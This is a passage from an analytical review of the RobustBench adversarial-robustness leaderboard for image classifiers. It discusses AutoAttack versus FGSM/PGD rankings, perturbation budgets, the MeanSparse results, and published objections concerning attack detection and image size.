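Leaving out an attack and taking fewer steps should raise accuracy, so neither explains the lower ImageNet figure for Xu and colleagues' model. The cause is probably a difference in the test images or how they were prepared. The shortened test also reversed the order of the two ImageNet models. It is adequate for showing a large difference on the same images, such as the 5.6-point gain the paper reports for Jia and colleagues' network, but not for placing a model on the leaderboard.

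*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including robustness. Most of the models had no adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced nearly all of these to below 10% accuracy, so its results could hardly distinguish between them. The paper measured robustness with FGSM and PGD instead, dividing each model's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy and combining the results for the two attacks.

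The two tests agreed only partly on the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Hesse and colleagues point out that most of their broader conclusions stayed the same under AutoAttack. The sizes of the effects did not, as the averages for three groups show:

| Group of models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
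| Ordinary training, 600-epoch recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The longer ordinary training seems almost as good as adversarial training when models are tested with FGSM and PGD, but nearly all of that apparent robustness disappears under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack. A stronger test should not raise scores at the same perturbation budget, so the two tests probably used different settings.

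A smaller perturbation budget would be a better way to compare ordinary models, because it would leave more of them with accuracy above zero without weakening the attack's search. A minimum-norm attack would not require a budget.

### Objections to the leaderboard

One objection is that developers can fit their defences to AutoAttack. To prevent this, Croce and colleagues rely on the entry rules, the automatic warning and adaptive attacks that they invite from outsiders. The rules and the warning apply to every entry, but outsiders choose which models to attack, so a model that nobody has examined may keep a score that is too high.

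MeanSparse, a method for making trained models more robust, is an example of why the best known figure is useful. Six MeanSparse models in the tables have a counterpart with the same network design and almost the same ordinary accuracy. All six have lower robust accuracy than their counterparts, by 0.26 to 2.13 points. A likely explanation is that stronger attacks removed the gains the method first showed.

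Another objection is that one budget gives only one point on the robustness curve, and models can rank differently at other budgets. The fixed budget does let researchers compare many models trained for the same task. They can also download most of the models from RobustBench and measure the rest of the curve.

The 2020 table marks six models, including the TRADES network, as using a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of the fixed 8/255. The TRADES network's accuracy falls from 84.92% without an attack to 53.08% under attack. If accuracy fell linearly as the budget grew, the smaller budget would add about 0.4 points to its score, which is more than the typical gap between neighbouring models.

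In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Peter Lorenz and colleagues question how well the leaderboard's results apply to practical use. They attacked networks that had not been adversarially trained and ran a detector that looks for traces of an attack in the frequencies of an image or of the network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack made the network misclassify every image, but only 0.33% of the attacked images also escaped the detector when it used internal values, compared with 47% for DeepFool and 40.67% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

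This comparison favours the minimum-norm attacks, which need only tiny changes to fool an undefended network, while AutoAttack may use the whole budget. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on small pictures carry over to larger ones. In a test, the detector that sees only the image missed 11% of AutoAttack's changes on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 4.33% at 64 by 64. This test measured detection rather than the classifier's robustness, but the leaderboard gives some support to their doubt. The design from *Robust Principles*, a 2023 paper on network architecture, came fourth on CIFAR-10 and 17th on ImageNet, though it used a different network size for each. The separate ImageNet table partly answers the objection for ℓ∞ attacks, but there is no equivalent for ℓ2.

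Norm balls also cover only a narrow range of image changes. The introductory example in Croce and colleagues' software tests four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three ℓ∞-robust models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Results averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, are more favourable to robust models. One large ℓ∞-robust model, trained on extra images, has an average accuracy of 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary model.
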